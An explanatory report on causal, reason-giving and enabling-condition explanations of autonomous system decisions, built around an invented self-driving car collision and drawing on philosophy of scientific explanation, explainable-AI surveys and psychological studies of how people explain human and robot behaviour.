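# Causal, Reason-Giving and Enabling-Condition Explanations of Autonomous System Decisions

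## What are causal, reason-giving and enabling-condition explanations?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a person approving each one. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) defines an autonomous robotic system as one whose controlling software can make decisions without human intervention. The 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an engineering association, also covers software without a physical body, such as chatbots and programs that recommend a medical diagnosis. When an autonomous system does something harmful or surprising, people who ask why may want different kinds of explanation. A causal explanation names what produced the decision. A reason-giving explanation names what counted in favour of the decision in the system's own assessment,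 and an enabling-condition explanation names the standing circumstances that made the decision, or the harm, possible.

### The car case

An invented accident shows how the answers differ. At dusk a self-driving car comes up on a pedestrian whose packages half hide her. The car's classifier, the software that labels whatever the sensors pick up, gives a probability of 0.001 that the object ahead is a person. The designers have set the cost of striking a person at 1,000 and the cost of braking hard at 2, because another car is following closely and may run into the back. To keep the sum short, suppose that hard braking always stops the car in time, and that hitting anything other than a person costs nothing. Then:

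- expected cost of continuing: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1
- cost of braking: 2

Continuing is cheaper, so the car continues, and it hits her.

If the object has probability *p* of being a person, continuing has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, so the car brakes only when *p* is above 0.002. A score of 0.003 would have saved the pedestrian, even though it would still have meant that the object was very unlikely to be a person.

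A causal explanation names what produced a decision, so that changing it would have changed the decision or its probability. One causal explanation of why the car did not brake is that the packages she was carrying lowered the score. Had she been carrying nothing, the classifier would have put the probability above 0.002 and the car would have stopped. The definition includes changes in probability because systems with some randomness can respond differently to the same input.

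Another answer is that the car assessed braking as worse than continuing. This is a reason explanation, which names the considerations that counted in favor of the action in the agent's own assessment. The car's assessment is only the sum above, and philosophers dispute whether a machine that does such sums acts for reasons in the full sense.

The considerations that move an agent need not be good ones, or even true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, the consideration on which he acts. It is not a normative reason, which is a fact that counts for or against an action, because she was faithful. In the car case, the person in the road was an overwhelming normative reason to brake, but it entered the sum at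 a thousandth of its weight. Unlike Othello's belief, which was false, a probability of 0.001 does not become false because the unlikely event happened. Whether it was a good estimate depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a system states match how often the events occur.

Another kind of answer is that the operator permitted the car to drive after dark, and that the car had no independent backup brake (a separate device, with its own sensor, that stops the car for any obstacle regardless of the main software's decision). These are enabling conditions, meaning standing conditions without which the decision or harm could not have occurred, but which are not singled out as its cause. The permission had presumably been in force on many evenings when nobody was hurt. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer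 the field, gives a household example: installing a light switch enables someone to flip it, and flipping it causes the light to come on.

### The decision and the collision

The thing to be explained is called the explanandum, and the car case has two: the decision to continue and the collision. They are easy to treat as one because the collision followed from the decision within a second or two, but they have different explanations. The simplest way to see this is to change one fact at a time and ask how each would have been affected.

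| Fact cited in the answer | Kind of answer | If it had been otherwise, would the car still have continued? | Would it still have hit her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The packages half hid her | Causal | No | No |
| Braking cost more than continuing | Reason | No | No |
| The car had permission to drive after dark | Enabling condition | No, it would not have been on the road | No |
| The car had no independent backup brake | Enabling condition | Yes | No |

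The last row separates the two explananda. Fit the backup brake, and the planning software still compares 1 with 2 and still chooses to continue; the brake then overrides it and the pedestrian walks home. So the missing brake helps to explain the collision and contributes nothing to an explanation of the decision. (This holds because the sum has no term for the brake. In a car whose designers had lowered the cost of continuing wherever a backup was available, the brake would bear on the decision too.)

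Suppose the object had been an empty carton with the same score. The car would have made the same decision on the same grounds, and nobody would have asked about it. The fact that the object was a person matters a great deal to what happened next, but it could have affected the car's decision only through the score.

A manufacturer could therefore give a true and complete account of why its car continued and still leave much of the collision unexplained. The principle behind the IEEE standard is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. That principle concerns the system's behaviour, but a harm usually depends on more than the behaviour of one machine.

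### Decisions, policies and black boxes

Miller uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, whether the system sorts something into a category or selects an action. In that sense, the car made at least two decisions, the score and the choice to continue. It is less confusing to call only the choice "the decision" and treat the score as a step toward it.

A policy is the rule that takes a system from its situation to an action. The car's policy is to brake when 1,000 × *p* exceeds 2 and otherwise to continue. Explaining a policy differs from explaining a decision, so someone who has read the car's policy and approves of it may still want to know why the score was so low that evening. Besold and Uckelman (2018) point out in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that an explanation given before a system decides can generally cover only the mechanism, while one given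 afterwards can also cover the circumstances of the single case.

That may be hard to find out, because the classifier may be a black box, a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Besold and Uckelman adopt Jenna Burrell's list of three sources of this opacity. A company may keep the workings secret. The people affected may be unable to read code. Or the system may calculate with so many variables at once that people cannot follow it, even if they can read the code. Neural networks are usually opaque for this last reason.

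In the car example, the reason explanation is easy to get, because anyone with access to the planning software can read the costs and redo the sum. The causal explanation, that the packages lowered the score, is harder to get if the classifier is a neural network, because no line of the program mentions packages. If a single network ran from the cameras to the brakes, there would be no sum to read either.

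Nor is there just one causal explanation to look for. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a competent job applicant called Nora whom a hiring algorithm rejects, and traces the rejection back through five stages:

- the past CVs on which the developers trained the algorithm
- the training procedure
- the function that came out of the training
- the way the system turned Nora into a list of measured features
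- the features that made the difference to her result

Nora's question has a different answer at each stage, and a different choice at any stage might have changed the outcome. The packages in the car case correspond to the final stage. An engineer might reasonably ask about an earlier stage, such as how many people carrying large objects appeared in the training images.

Researchers in explainable AI try to supply answers of this sort. Miller describes explainable AI, loosely by his own account, as an agent revealing the causes of its own or another agent's decisions. The explainer therefore need not be the system that made the decision. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) also allow for this in their definitions in *In Terms of Explainability*, giving the example of a smart-home app that explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. They also found that researchers disagree about what an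 explanation has to achieve. Some require it to make a typical member of its audience understand the matter, while others require only that it contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues choose the weaker requirement because, they argue, explaining usually takes several exchanges and no single piece of information settles the question. That seems right for accidents, where the answers tend to come in stages.

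### Explanations, facts and justifications

The verb "explain" can take either a person or a fact as its subject. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separates four uses of it. We can say that a teacher explains the nerve impulse to a class, that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it, that a set of equations explains it, and, a little oddly, that the teacher's mental picture of the process explains it. It makes no sense to say that the teacher and the ions together explain the impulse, which shows that "explain" has different meanings in those two uses.

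Throughout this report, an explanation is an answer that somebody or something gives, and the packages, the costs and the missing brake are facts that an answer cites. An answer can be wrong about the facts. Craver, for example, imagines students who faithfully learn from their teacher that black holes inside the cell produce the nerve impulse. The facts can also be recorded without anybody having an explanation. The IEEE Standards Association page *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes data recorders that showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Miller argues that even a full causal chain, extracted from the system and displayed, is not yet an explanation, because most people could not interpret it.

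Whether a fact works as an explanation depends partly on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman give five true answers to the question "Why is that car red?", among them that the paint reflects light of a certain wavelength, that the owner's favourite colour is red, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock. The answer about wavelength suits a physics lesson but doesn't help a friend who knows that the owner likes blue. Besold and Uckelman also say that a practical explanation need not be true so long as it approximates the truth. A safety engineer should disagree, or at least want to know how close the approximation is. If the packages had no effect on the score, "the packages lowered the score" fails as a causal explanation, even if it satisfies the person who asked.

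A justification differs from these explanations. In the definition Miller adopts, it gives grounds for thinking a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. For example, the manufacturer might justify the car's not braking by saying that a car that braked for every object scoring 0.001 would cause more injuries from behind than it prevented in front. That justification might be sound, and the manufacturer could offer it even if the car had actually continued because of a wiring fault.

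### Rival uses of the same labels

Researchers use these labels inconsistently, and some nearly reverse their meanings, partly because "why" is ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the word can mean "how come?" or "what for?". For example, planets are round because of physics and their roundness has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll.

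In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) avoid calling one kind of explanation "causal" because in everyday speech the word covers any reason. They call answers that cite preceding factors "mechanistic" and answers that cite goals or purposes "teleological". They add that teleological answers are still implicitly causal. For example, a car stops for pedestrians because it computed that not stopping would be worse.

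In the car case too, the cost comparison meets the definition of a cause, because the car would have braked if the designers had set the cost of braking at 0.5 instead of 2. Reason explanations and causal explanations therefore overlap. A reason explanation adds the claim that the consideration favoured the action in the agent's assessment. The packages changed a number, but no term in the sum represents them, so they did not favour any action in that assessment.

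Luckcuck and colleagues use "causal" in a sense further from the definitions above, applying it to explanations that cite the goal of a behaviour. They design explanations for robots controlled by a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. In their worked example, an operator asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it went to one waypoint instead of another. The rover replies that its sensors show an obstacle on the way and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles, which is a reason explanation by those definitions.

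They also use "enabling conditions" for an agent's guards, which are tests in the program that must pass before a plan can run. The term is broader here, and closer to the enabling factors in the psychologist Bertram Malle's scheme for how people explain one another's behaviour. Guards are part of the agent's own assessment, but the term here also covers conditions the agent never assesses. The missing backup brake counts as an enabling condition even though nothing in the car's software checks for it.

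## What makes an answer to a why-question an explanation?

A true answer to a why-question may explain nothing. If the collision in the car case happened on a Tuesday, answering "because it was Tuesday" doesn't help investigators understand why the car crashed. Philosophers of science have tried since the 1940s to say what such an answer lacks. They took most of their examples from physics and minor household accidents, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that they generally assumed scientific and everyday explanations have much in common. Their accounts differ over whether reasons and enabling conditions explain anything in their own right, or only by adding information about causes.

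### Deriving the event from laws

For Carl Hempel, whose papers set the terms of the modern debate, explaining an event meant deducing it from true premises, at least one of them a law of nature. Take an oar that looks bent where it enters the water. The law of refraction, together with the facts that the oar is straight and partly submerged, entails that it will look bent to someone in the boat. The deduction shows that the appearance was to be expected, and Hempel thought that explanations give understanding in this way. (He added a statistical version for outcomes that the premises make only highly probable.)

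The car's decision seems to fit the pattern:

- The car brakes if 1,000 × *p* exceeds 2, and otherwise continues.
- On this occasion *p* was 0.001.
- Therefore the car continued.

The first line is barely a law, because it holds for only one product and only until the next software update. Biologists and economists also rely on generalisations that have exceptions or a narrow scope, and philosophers disagree about whether to call those laws or to drop the requirement that an explanation include a law. Early AI researchers produced explanations of much the same form. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) points out that explaining the output of a rule-based program such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, consisted of inferring that output from the rules.

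The best-known counterexample to Hempel's account is a flagpole. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows that light travels in straight lines can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The car case is similar. An investigator who has lost the log can infer from the car's rule, and from the fact that it continued, that *p* was at most 0.002. This inference is sound and could be very useful, but it does not explain why the score was low.

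An argument can also fail to explain its conclusion because a premise is irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, no man who does so gets pregnant, and therefore Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason Jones does not get pregnant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obvious diagnosis is that neither the pills nor the shadow causes what it is supposed to explain. Hempel's followers would have wanted an account of causation before accepting this diagnosis.

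### Tracing the process

In a 1984 book, Salmon argued that to explain an event is to trace the causal processes and interactions that led up to it and that make it up. He held that causes are physical processes that can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball keeps its scuff as it flies, whereas a dent in a shadow's outline disappears as soon as whatever made the dent stops following the shadow. Two processes interact when they meet and both are left changed, as when two cars collide and dent each other. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon says that the most persuasive examples for a causal view are explanations of particular occurrences, and that airplane crashes and other disasters supply many of them.

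In the car case, the trace would run from the light bouncing off the packages, through the camera and the processor, to the wheels. It would also include details that do not explain the car's decision. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock raised this objection to Salmon's account using the example of a cue ball, which may carry chalk as well as momentum when it strikes another ball. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum explains how the second ball moves. Similarly, the colour of the pedestrian's coat travels into the classifier along with the outline of her packages, and a complete record of the classifier's calculations would not by itself show which of the two lowered the score. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and proposed adding statistical information about what depends on what, but the same statistics can often fit several causal structures.

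Absences are a second difficulty. A backup brake that nobody fitted transmits nothing to the collision, so the account, taken literally, leaves the missing brake out of the explanation. Many philosophers have been reluctant to accept that result for omissions in general, and accident investigators would find it hard to work with.

### What would change under an intervention

James Woodward's account avoids both difficulties by defining causation in terms of what would happen in an experiment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets it out, *C* causes *E* if and only if some possible intervention that changed *C* would also change *E* or its probability. An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value from outside, in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor.

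Suppose the manufacturer's records show low scores for pedestrians with packages. The packages may cause the low scores, or people may tend to carry their shopping home at dusk, when the cameras work poorly. An engineer could intervene on the packages, changing nothing else, by having the same woman cross the same road in the same light, once with them and once without.

On Woodward's account an explanation contains a generalisation of this causal kind and the actual values of the factors in it, and it must say how the outcome would have differed if those values had been different. A textbook case is the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

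*E* = λ / (2π ε₀ *r*)

Here λ is the charge per unit length, *r* is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the field if someone doubled the charge or moved twice as far away. It does not include the wire's colour, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Jones's pills are left out of the explanation of his case for the same reason. This also solves the flagpole problem, because lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the lamp does not change the pole.

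The car's rule does well by this standard, because it tells us which scores and which costs would have made the car brake.

An explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would happen if conditions were different. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground, whereas Newton's also predicts how the fall would differ if the earth had another mass. Likewise, "the score was below the threshold of 0.002" explains why the car continued, but an answer that derives the threshold from the two costs is deeper because it also shows what would have changed the threshold. Installing the same software in a million cars would give the rule more instances without making the explanation deeper.

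Some critics object that if answering more of these questions always makes an explanation better, the most detailed explanation is always the best. A list of every numerical weight in the classifier would then be better than an answer that mentioned packages. One reply is that a coarse fact can make finer ones irrelevant. Given a score of 0.001, the weights behind it make no further difference to the planning software's choice. This reply works for explaining the decision, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the score was 0.001.

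### Why this rather than that?

For any one event, more factors pass Woodward's test than anyone wants to hear. The question partly determines which ones to give. Bas van Fraassen (1980) divided a why-question into the event asked about, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that the answer must bear to them. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may mean why it is no longer straight, or why it is warped when another conductor is straight. They may want to know what bent it, or what purpose the bend serves in the power station.

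Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole case. In his story, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow also explains the height, because the builder wanted a shadow of exactly that length. Philip Kitcher and Salmon answered that the builder's desire for the shadow explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen put no limit on which relations can make an answer explanatory. Without a limit, one could invent "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science recognises no such influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is then mostly science that separates explanations from other answers.

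A stricter account keeps the contrast and requires the answer to be a cause. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains the difference. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why he fell ill and Jones did not. The explanation must cite a cause of the first outcome that has no counterpart in the other case.

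Lipton prefers this to a proposal by David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of what happened that would not have caused the alternative. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

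In the car case, too, the answer depends on the contrast. Suppose the planning software compares only braking and continuing, and never evaluates swerving.

| Question | What answers it | What no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car continue rather than brake? | Continuing had an expected cost of 1, and braking cost 2 | The lack of a swerving option |
| Why did it continue rather than swerve? | The software has no swerving option | The score and both costs |
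| Why did it continue this evening, when it braked for a pedestrian yesterday? | The packages half hid this pedestrian, and yesterday's carried nothing | The costs, which were the same on both evenings |
| Why did it hit her, when another car with the same software and the same score stopped in time? | The other car had an independent backup brake | Everything about the decision |

A classifier score of 0.003 would have made the car brake, but no score would have made it swerve. The packages therefore help explain why the car didn't brake, because they lowered the expected cost of continuing, but they are irrelevant to why it didn't swerve. An engineer who is asked "why didn't it avoid her?" needs to find out whether the question is about braking or swerving, because the failure to brake points to the classifier and the failure to swerve points to a missing manoeuvre.

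Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when both cases really happened, as with Smith and Jones. In the first two rows of the table, the alternative never happened. He suggests that we would like to compare the case with a version of itself that had a different outcome, but often use a real case instead. For example, we use yesterday's pedestrian in place of this evening's pedestrian without her packages.

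Researchers in explainable AI often treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" explanations as the same thing, but Mattioli and colleagues distinguish them. A contrastive question can have a purely factual answer, such as "yesterday's pedestrian carried nothing." A counterfactual explanation is hypothetical, such as "the car would have braked if the score had been above 0.002."

### Does it depend on who is asking?

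Hempel could have agreed that our interests determine which question we ask. The dispute is over what determines whether a given fact explains the event once the question is completely specified. Realists hold that this depends only on how the world is. Salmon defends a realist view on which explaining an event means fitting it into patterns that exist whether or not anyone has noticed them.

Besold and Uckelman disagree, arguing that causes and reasons can exist without anybody knowing about them but explanations cannot, because an explanation meets a particular person's need to know something. (They use "reason" broadly, for any fact that answers a why-question, so the wavelength of light from a car's paint counts as one.) They also require an explanation to suit the purpose of the question and enable the person to act in a more informed way. A bank that tells a rejected applicant "the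 algorithm outputted a 'no'" has given her a reason for the refusal but, like a parent who says "because I said so", has explained very little.

Besold and Uckelman argue mainly against Robert Nozick, who treated explanation as a fixed relation among truths. On his account, nothing explains itself, no two things explain each other, and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z. Besold and Uckelman reply that brute facts explain themselves, and that two equivalent mathematical statements, the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma, can each explain the other, depending on which one a person learned first. Neither example should trouble a realist about causal explanation, since philosophers more often take a brute fact to have no explanation, and mathematical statements do not cause one another. The objection to chains of explanation is stronger, because every link between the founding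 of the car company and the collision may hold without the founding explaining the collision to anyone.

Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, so no single answer from a system is guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone. A manufacturer could still guarantee that the facts in the answer made a difference to the decision. Besold and Uckelman allow that "Zeus threw a thunderbolt" can explain thunder to somebody, but they call it a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. A realist would say that it was never an explanation. The two views may not differ much in practice, since on both the statement is no basis for a repair.

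### What Miller carried into explainable AI

Much of this philosophy reached AI researchers through Miller's survey, which drew on more than 250 publications, many of them in psychology. He argued that researchers in explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and he highlighted four findings that he thought most of them did not know:

- People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid.
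- They expect one or two causes rather than the complete set, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick.
- Statistics satisfy them less than causes do.
- Explaining is a social exchange, in which the explainer allows for what the other person seems to believe already.

The third finding is plausible in the car case because the pedestrian's family would learn little from hearing that only one in a thousand such objects is a person.

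Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, following Lipton. He thinks the contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to find only the difference between the two. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and a user asks why not a spider, "it has six legs" is enough, and the program doesn't need to mention the wings or eyes. But the program may have to guess the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

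Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions, usually those people ask out of curiosity, have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain instead. An accident inquiry probably needs both a contrast with a foil and a causal chain, since it begins with a surprise and ends with a full history. It would be dangerous in such an inquiry to follow Miller's suggestion that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to trust a system and act in some positive way.

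The survey leaves out non-causal explanation, which is a common complaint about it. Miller explicitly puts non-causal definitions out of scope, giving as examples explaining what happened and explaining what someone meant by a remark. The omission is smaller than it sounds, because he discusses beliefs, desires, intentions and purposes at length, but he does not ask whether these explain in a different way from causes. A reader who learned the philosophy from the survey could easily suppose that philosophers had settled that question.

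### Causal information or separate kinds?

Philosophers still disagree about whether every answer to a why-question is causal. In Marc Lange's example, 23 strawberries cannot be divided evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Similarly, the car's threshold is 0.002 because 2 divided by 1,000 is 0.002. Michael Strevens holds that all legitimate explanations convey causal information, including apparently mathematical ones, and many philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms also take all explanation to be causal. Woodward's account covers only causal explanations, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it need not deny that other kinds exist.

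If all explanation is causal, a reason explains a decision only by being one of its causes, as Donald Davidson argued about human action. The car's cost comparison meets this condition. Accounts of explanation differ in how they treat enabling conditions. If the collision is explained by deducing it, as Hempel proposed, the absence of a backup brake is one more premise, with the same standing as the packages. Salmon's account, which explains events by causal processes, leaves that absence out.

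Woodward's test counts both reasons and enabling conditions as causes, since the cost of braking and the missing backup brake both pass it. The packages pass it too, so the test cannot show that the cost of braking was a consideration in the car's assessment and the packages were not. It also does not distinguish enabling conditions from other causes. Lipton's contrasts help a little, since they show when a standing condition becomes the answer, as the missing brake does in the last row of the table. But on his account the condition is still a cause, and citing it is not a separate kind of explanation.

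Van Fraassen allows causal, reason-giving and enabling-condition explanations to be three independent kinds, since what produced a decision, what counted in its favour and what made it possible could each be related to the question in a different way. He gives no general ground for accepting these relations and rejecting astral influence, so anyone who offers a reason explanation of a machine's decision has to show separately that the machine makes an assessment at all. Besold and Uckelman are even more permissive, and accept several explanations of one event without saying how they are related. This does no harm when the question is why a car is red, but investigators of a collision need to know how the packages, the cost comparison and the missing brake are related before they can decide what to fix.

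## Do people explain machines' actions as they explain human actions?

Psychologists who study explanation have mostly collected the answers that people give, and left aside what makes an answer correct. Bertram Malle's folk-conceptual theory, developed since the 1990s, holds that people sort these answers into kinds without any training in philosophy. According to the theory, people first judge whether the behaviour was intentional, and so treat "why did she do that?" quite differently from "why did the bridge fall down?"

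### Causes, reasons and what lies behind them

*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) illustrates the difference between reasons and causes with a student called Anne. If Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, that wish was her reason for studying. If she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well, the wish was a cause but not a reason, since she did not choose to be nervous.

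Unintentional behaviour gets only causes. For intentional behaviour, people choose between reasons, the causal history of those reasons, and enabling factors. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, gives examples of each:

- **Cause:** Anne yawned in the lecture because she hadn't slept enough.
- **Reason:** Jarron gave in because he wanted to end the argument.
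- **Causal history of reasons:** Jarron gave in because he is good-natured.
- **Enabling factor:** Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee.

Jarron's good nature helps to explain why he wanted the argument to end, but he did not think "I am good-natured, so I should give in." The coffee explains how Phoebe managed to finish her work, but not why she meant to. Malle says that enabling factors answer "how was this possible?" rather than "why?", and that people rarely cite them.

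Someone who explains an action by giving a reason assumes that the agent was at least dimly aware of that reason and thought it reasonable grounds for acting. The explanation makes no sense without the first assumption. For example, we can't say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, and then add that she didn't know he had helped.

To study all this, researchers collect explanations in people's own words and train coders to sort them. The coder asks up to three questions:

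1. Does the speaker see the behaviour as intentional? If not, the explanation is a cause.
2. If so, does it explain only the action, or also the intention? If only the action, it is an enabling factor.
3. If it explains the intention, did the agent have this consideration in mind when forming it? If so, it is a reason, and otherwise it is causal history.

Each explanation then gets a three-digit code. "Anne refused the salesman's offer because it was too high" becomes 422. The 4 marks a reason stated without a verb such as "thought", the first 2 means it concerns the situation, and the last 2 means it is a belief. Coders often can't determine the code from the words alone. "Because she was hungry" is probably a reason if Anne stole some peaches, but only causal history if she invited Ben to lunch, since hunger does not explain why she asked him along.

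The coder decides whether behaviour counts as intentional by what the speaker thinks, even if the speaker seems to be wrong. The coder therefore doesn't need to know how a machine works to code an explanation of its behaviour correctly. Suppose a bystander in the car case says that the car didn't brake because packages half hid the pedestrian. The packages belong to the causal history of the car's reasons if she thinks it chose to continue, but they are a plain cause if she thinks it malfunctioned.

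Malle's enabling factors are also narrower than enabling conditions, because they explain only how an agent succeeded in doing what it intended. Nobody intended the collision, so a coder would classify the missing backup brake as a cause. The permission to drive after dark could be an enabling factor for the evening trip, but not for the accident.

### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Psychologists before Malle usually sorted explanations by whether they cited the person or the situation. In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to their dispositions. Textbooks came to treat this as established, but Malle later pooled 173 studies and found an average effect close to zero.

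Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002), argue that the person-situation scheme lumps together answers that work differently. Suppose Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought he broke the window" and "because she is a tyrant" both cite the person, but only the first is meant to capture how Jessie decided. The situation category has the same problem. Someone might yell at a man because he broke the window, or because it was hot outside. The broken window is a reason for yelling, whereas the heat is only part of the background.

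Malle's theory predicts that people explaining their own actions (actors) give more reasons than people explaining someone else's (observers), who often have to rely on causal history instead. Malle and colleagues tested this prediction against the older one in six studies of undergraduates. In the table, *d* is the difference between actors and observers in standard deviations, and positive values are in the predicted direction.

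| Study | What participants explained | Participants | Reasons versus causal history (*d*) | Person versus situation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour of their own and of others that they remembered trying to explain | 139 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Behaviours the researchers chose, such as telling a lie | 221 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | Whatever came up in conversation | 76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Surprising or puzzling actions, their own and other people's | 398 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
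| 5 | Events from a recorded account of a conflict | 100 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 6 | Events from a recorded personal story | 58 | 1.03 | −0.05 |

When the team added three more of its own studies, the gap in reasons averaged 0.69 and the gap between person and situation averaged 0.03. Actors also cited more beliefs relative to desires (0.40) and more often left out verbs such as "thought" (0.45). Study 2 found a sizeable difference between person and situation, but only for intentional behaviour, and it did not appear in the other five studies.

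The old scheme therefore misses a real difference. It also puts too much emphasis on stable personality traits, which only 5% of the explanations mentioned, while 44% gave the actor's reasons and another 23% cited other mental states. The scheme may suit machines even less. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* suggests that people who think of a robot as programmed may treat the program as both its situation and its personality.

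These results come from North American students, and the team that proposed the theory also wrote the coding scheme. The results also don't show whether actors give more reasons because they know their own reasons. In Study 6, the researchers asked about half the participants to make the actor look good (the figures in the table are for the other half). Observers given this instruction offered 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 for observers without it and 1.79 for actors without it. These observers were strangers who had heard only a recorded story, so they must have inferred the extra reasons or made them up. The groups were small, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Still, it suggests that someone who gives many reasons may not know why the agent acted. A manufacturer explaining its own car's behaviour after a collision has a similar motive to make the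 car look good.

### From people to robots

Maartje de Graaf and Malle extended the theory to machines in a 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. According to Miller, they argued that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf recommend that a robot explain its intentional actions by giving reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires, and explain accidental events by their causes. The robot must therefore be able to tell the two apart. The car, for example, would give a reason for continuing towards an object with a score of 0.001, but a cause for skidding on ice. Thellman and de Graaf accept that engineers may need something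 else, such as a decision tree, to trace and verify what the system did.

The evidence supports fairly well the prediction that people explain machines' actions as they explain human actions. Thellman and de Graaf cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle, which compared explanations of robot and human behaviour, as evidence that people spontaneously apply the same explanatory tools to both. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) reached a similar result with ratings in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. They showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours by either a person or a humanoid robot, and asked how plausible seven types of explanation were. In about 80% of comparisons, participants found the explanation equally plausible for both.

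Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions. Participants found a goal more plausible as the explanation for three negative behaviours when the robot performed them, and for one positive behaviour when the human did. Harris (2020) reports a similar pattern for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human-like minds to non-human things. Participants anthropomorphised more when explaining harmful behaviour than when explaining helpful behaviour, though this reversed when they predicted what the agent would do. People mostly want explanations from robots after errors or surprises, according to *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025). They may therefore be most inclined to see a purpose in a machine's behaviour when something has gone wrong.

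People do not seem to attribute a full human psychology to robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that when people described robots in human terms, they mostly cited perception, desire and thinking, and very rarely feeling or choice. Only two explanations mentioned an alternative the robot could have taken, so the way people talk will be little help to a system that has to guess the foil.

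### How people explain a self-driving car

In their driving study, which they presented at a conference in 2025, Gyevnar and colleagues asked people to explain traffic. They made 14 short animations of driving scenes viewed from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply because a ball has rolled out from behind a truck, and then a child appears. Each of 54 participants watched seven scenes and wrote answers to four prompts:

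- **Descriptive:** describe what the blue car did.
- **Teleological:** explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- **Mechanistic:** explain how the scenario influenced it.
- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

This produced 1,347 usable answers. The researchers set aside the descriptions and had 382 other people rate the remaining 986 answers on how satisfying, complete and detailed they were, and whether they helped the reader judge when to trust the car. The answers and ratings make up a public dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

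Raters slightly preferred answers to the teleological prompt over answers to the counterfactual one (a coefficient of 0.09), but answers to the mechanistic prompt did just as well (0.10). Whichever prompt an answer came from, raters thought more highly of it if they thought it mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This is better evidence that people value explanations that cite purposes, and it predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature the researchers measured. However, the same person judged what an answer mentioned and how good it was, so a rater who liked an answer may have marked it generously on everything.

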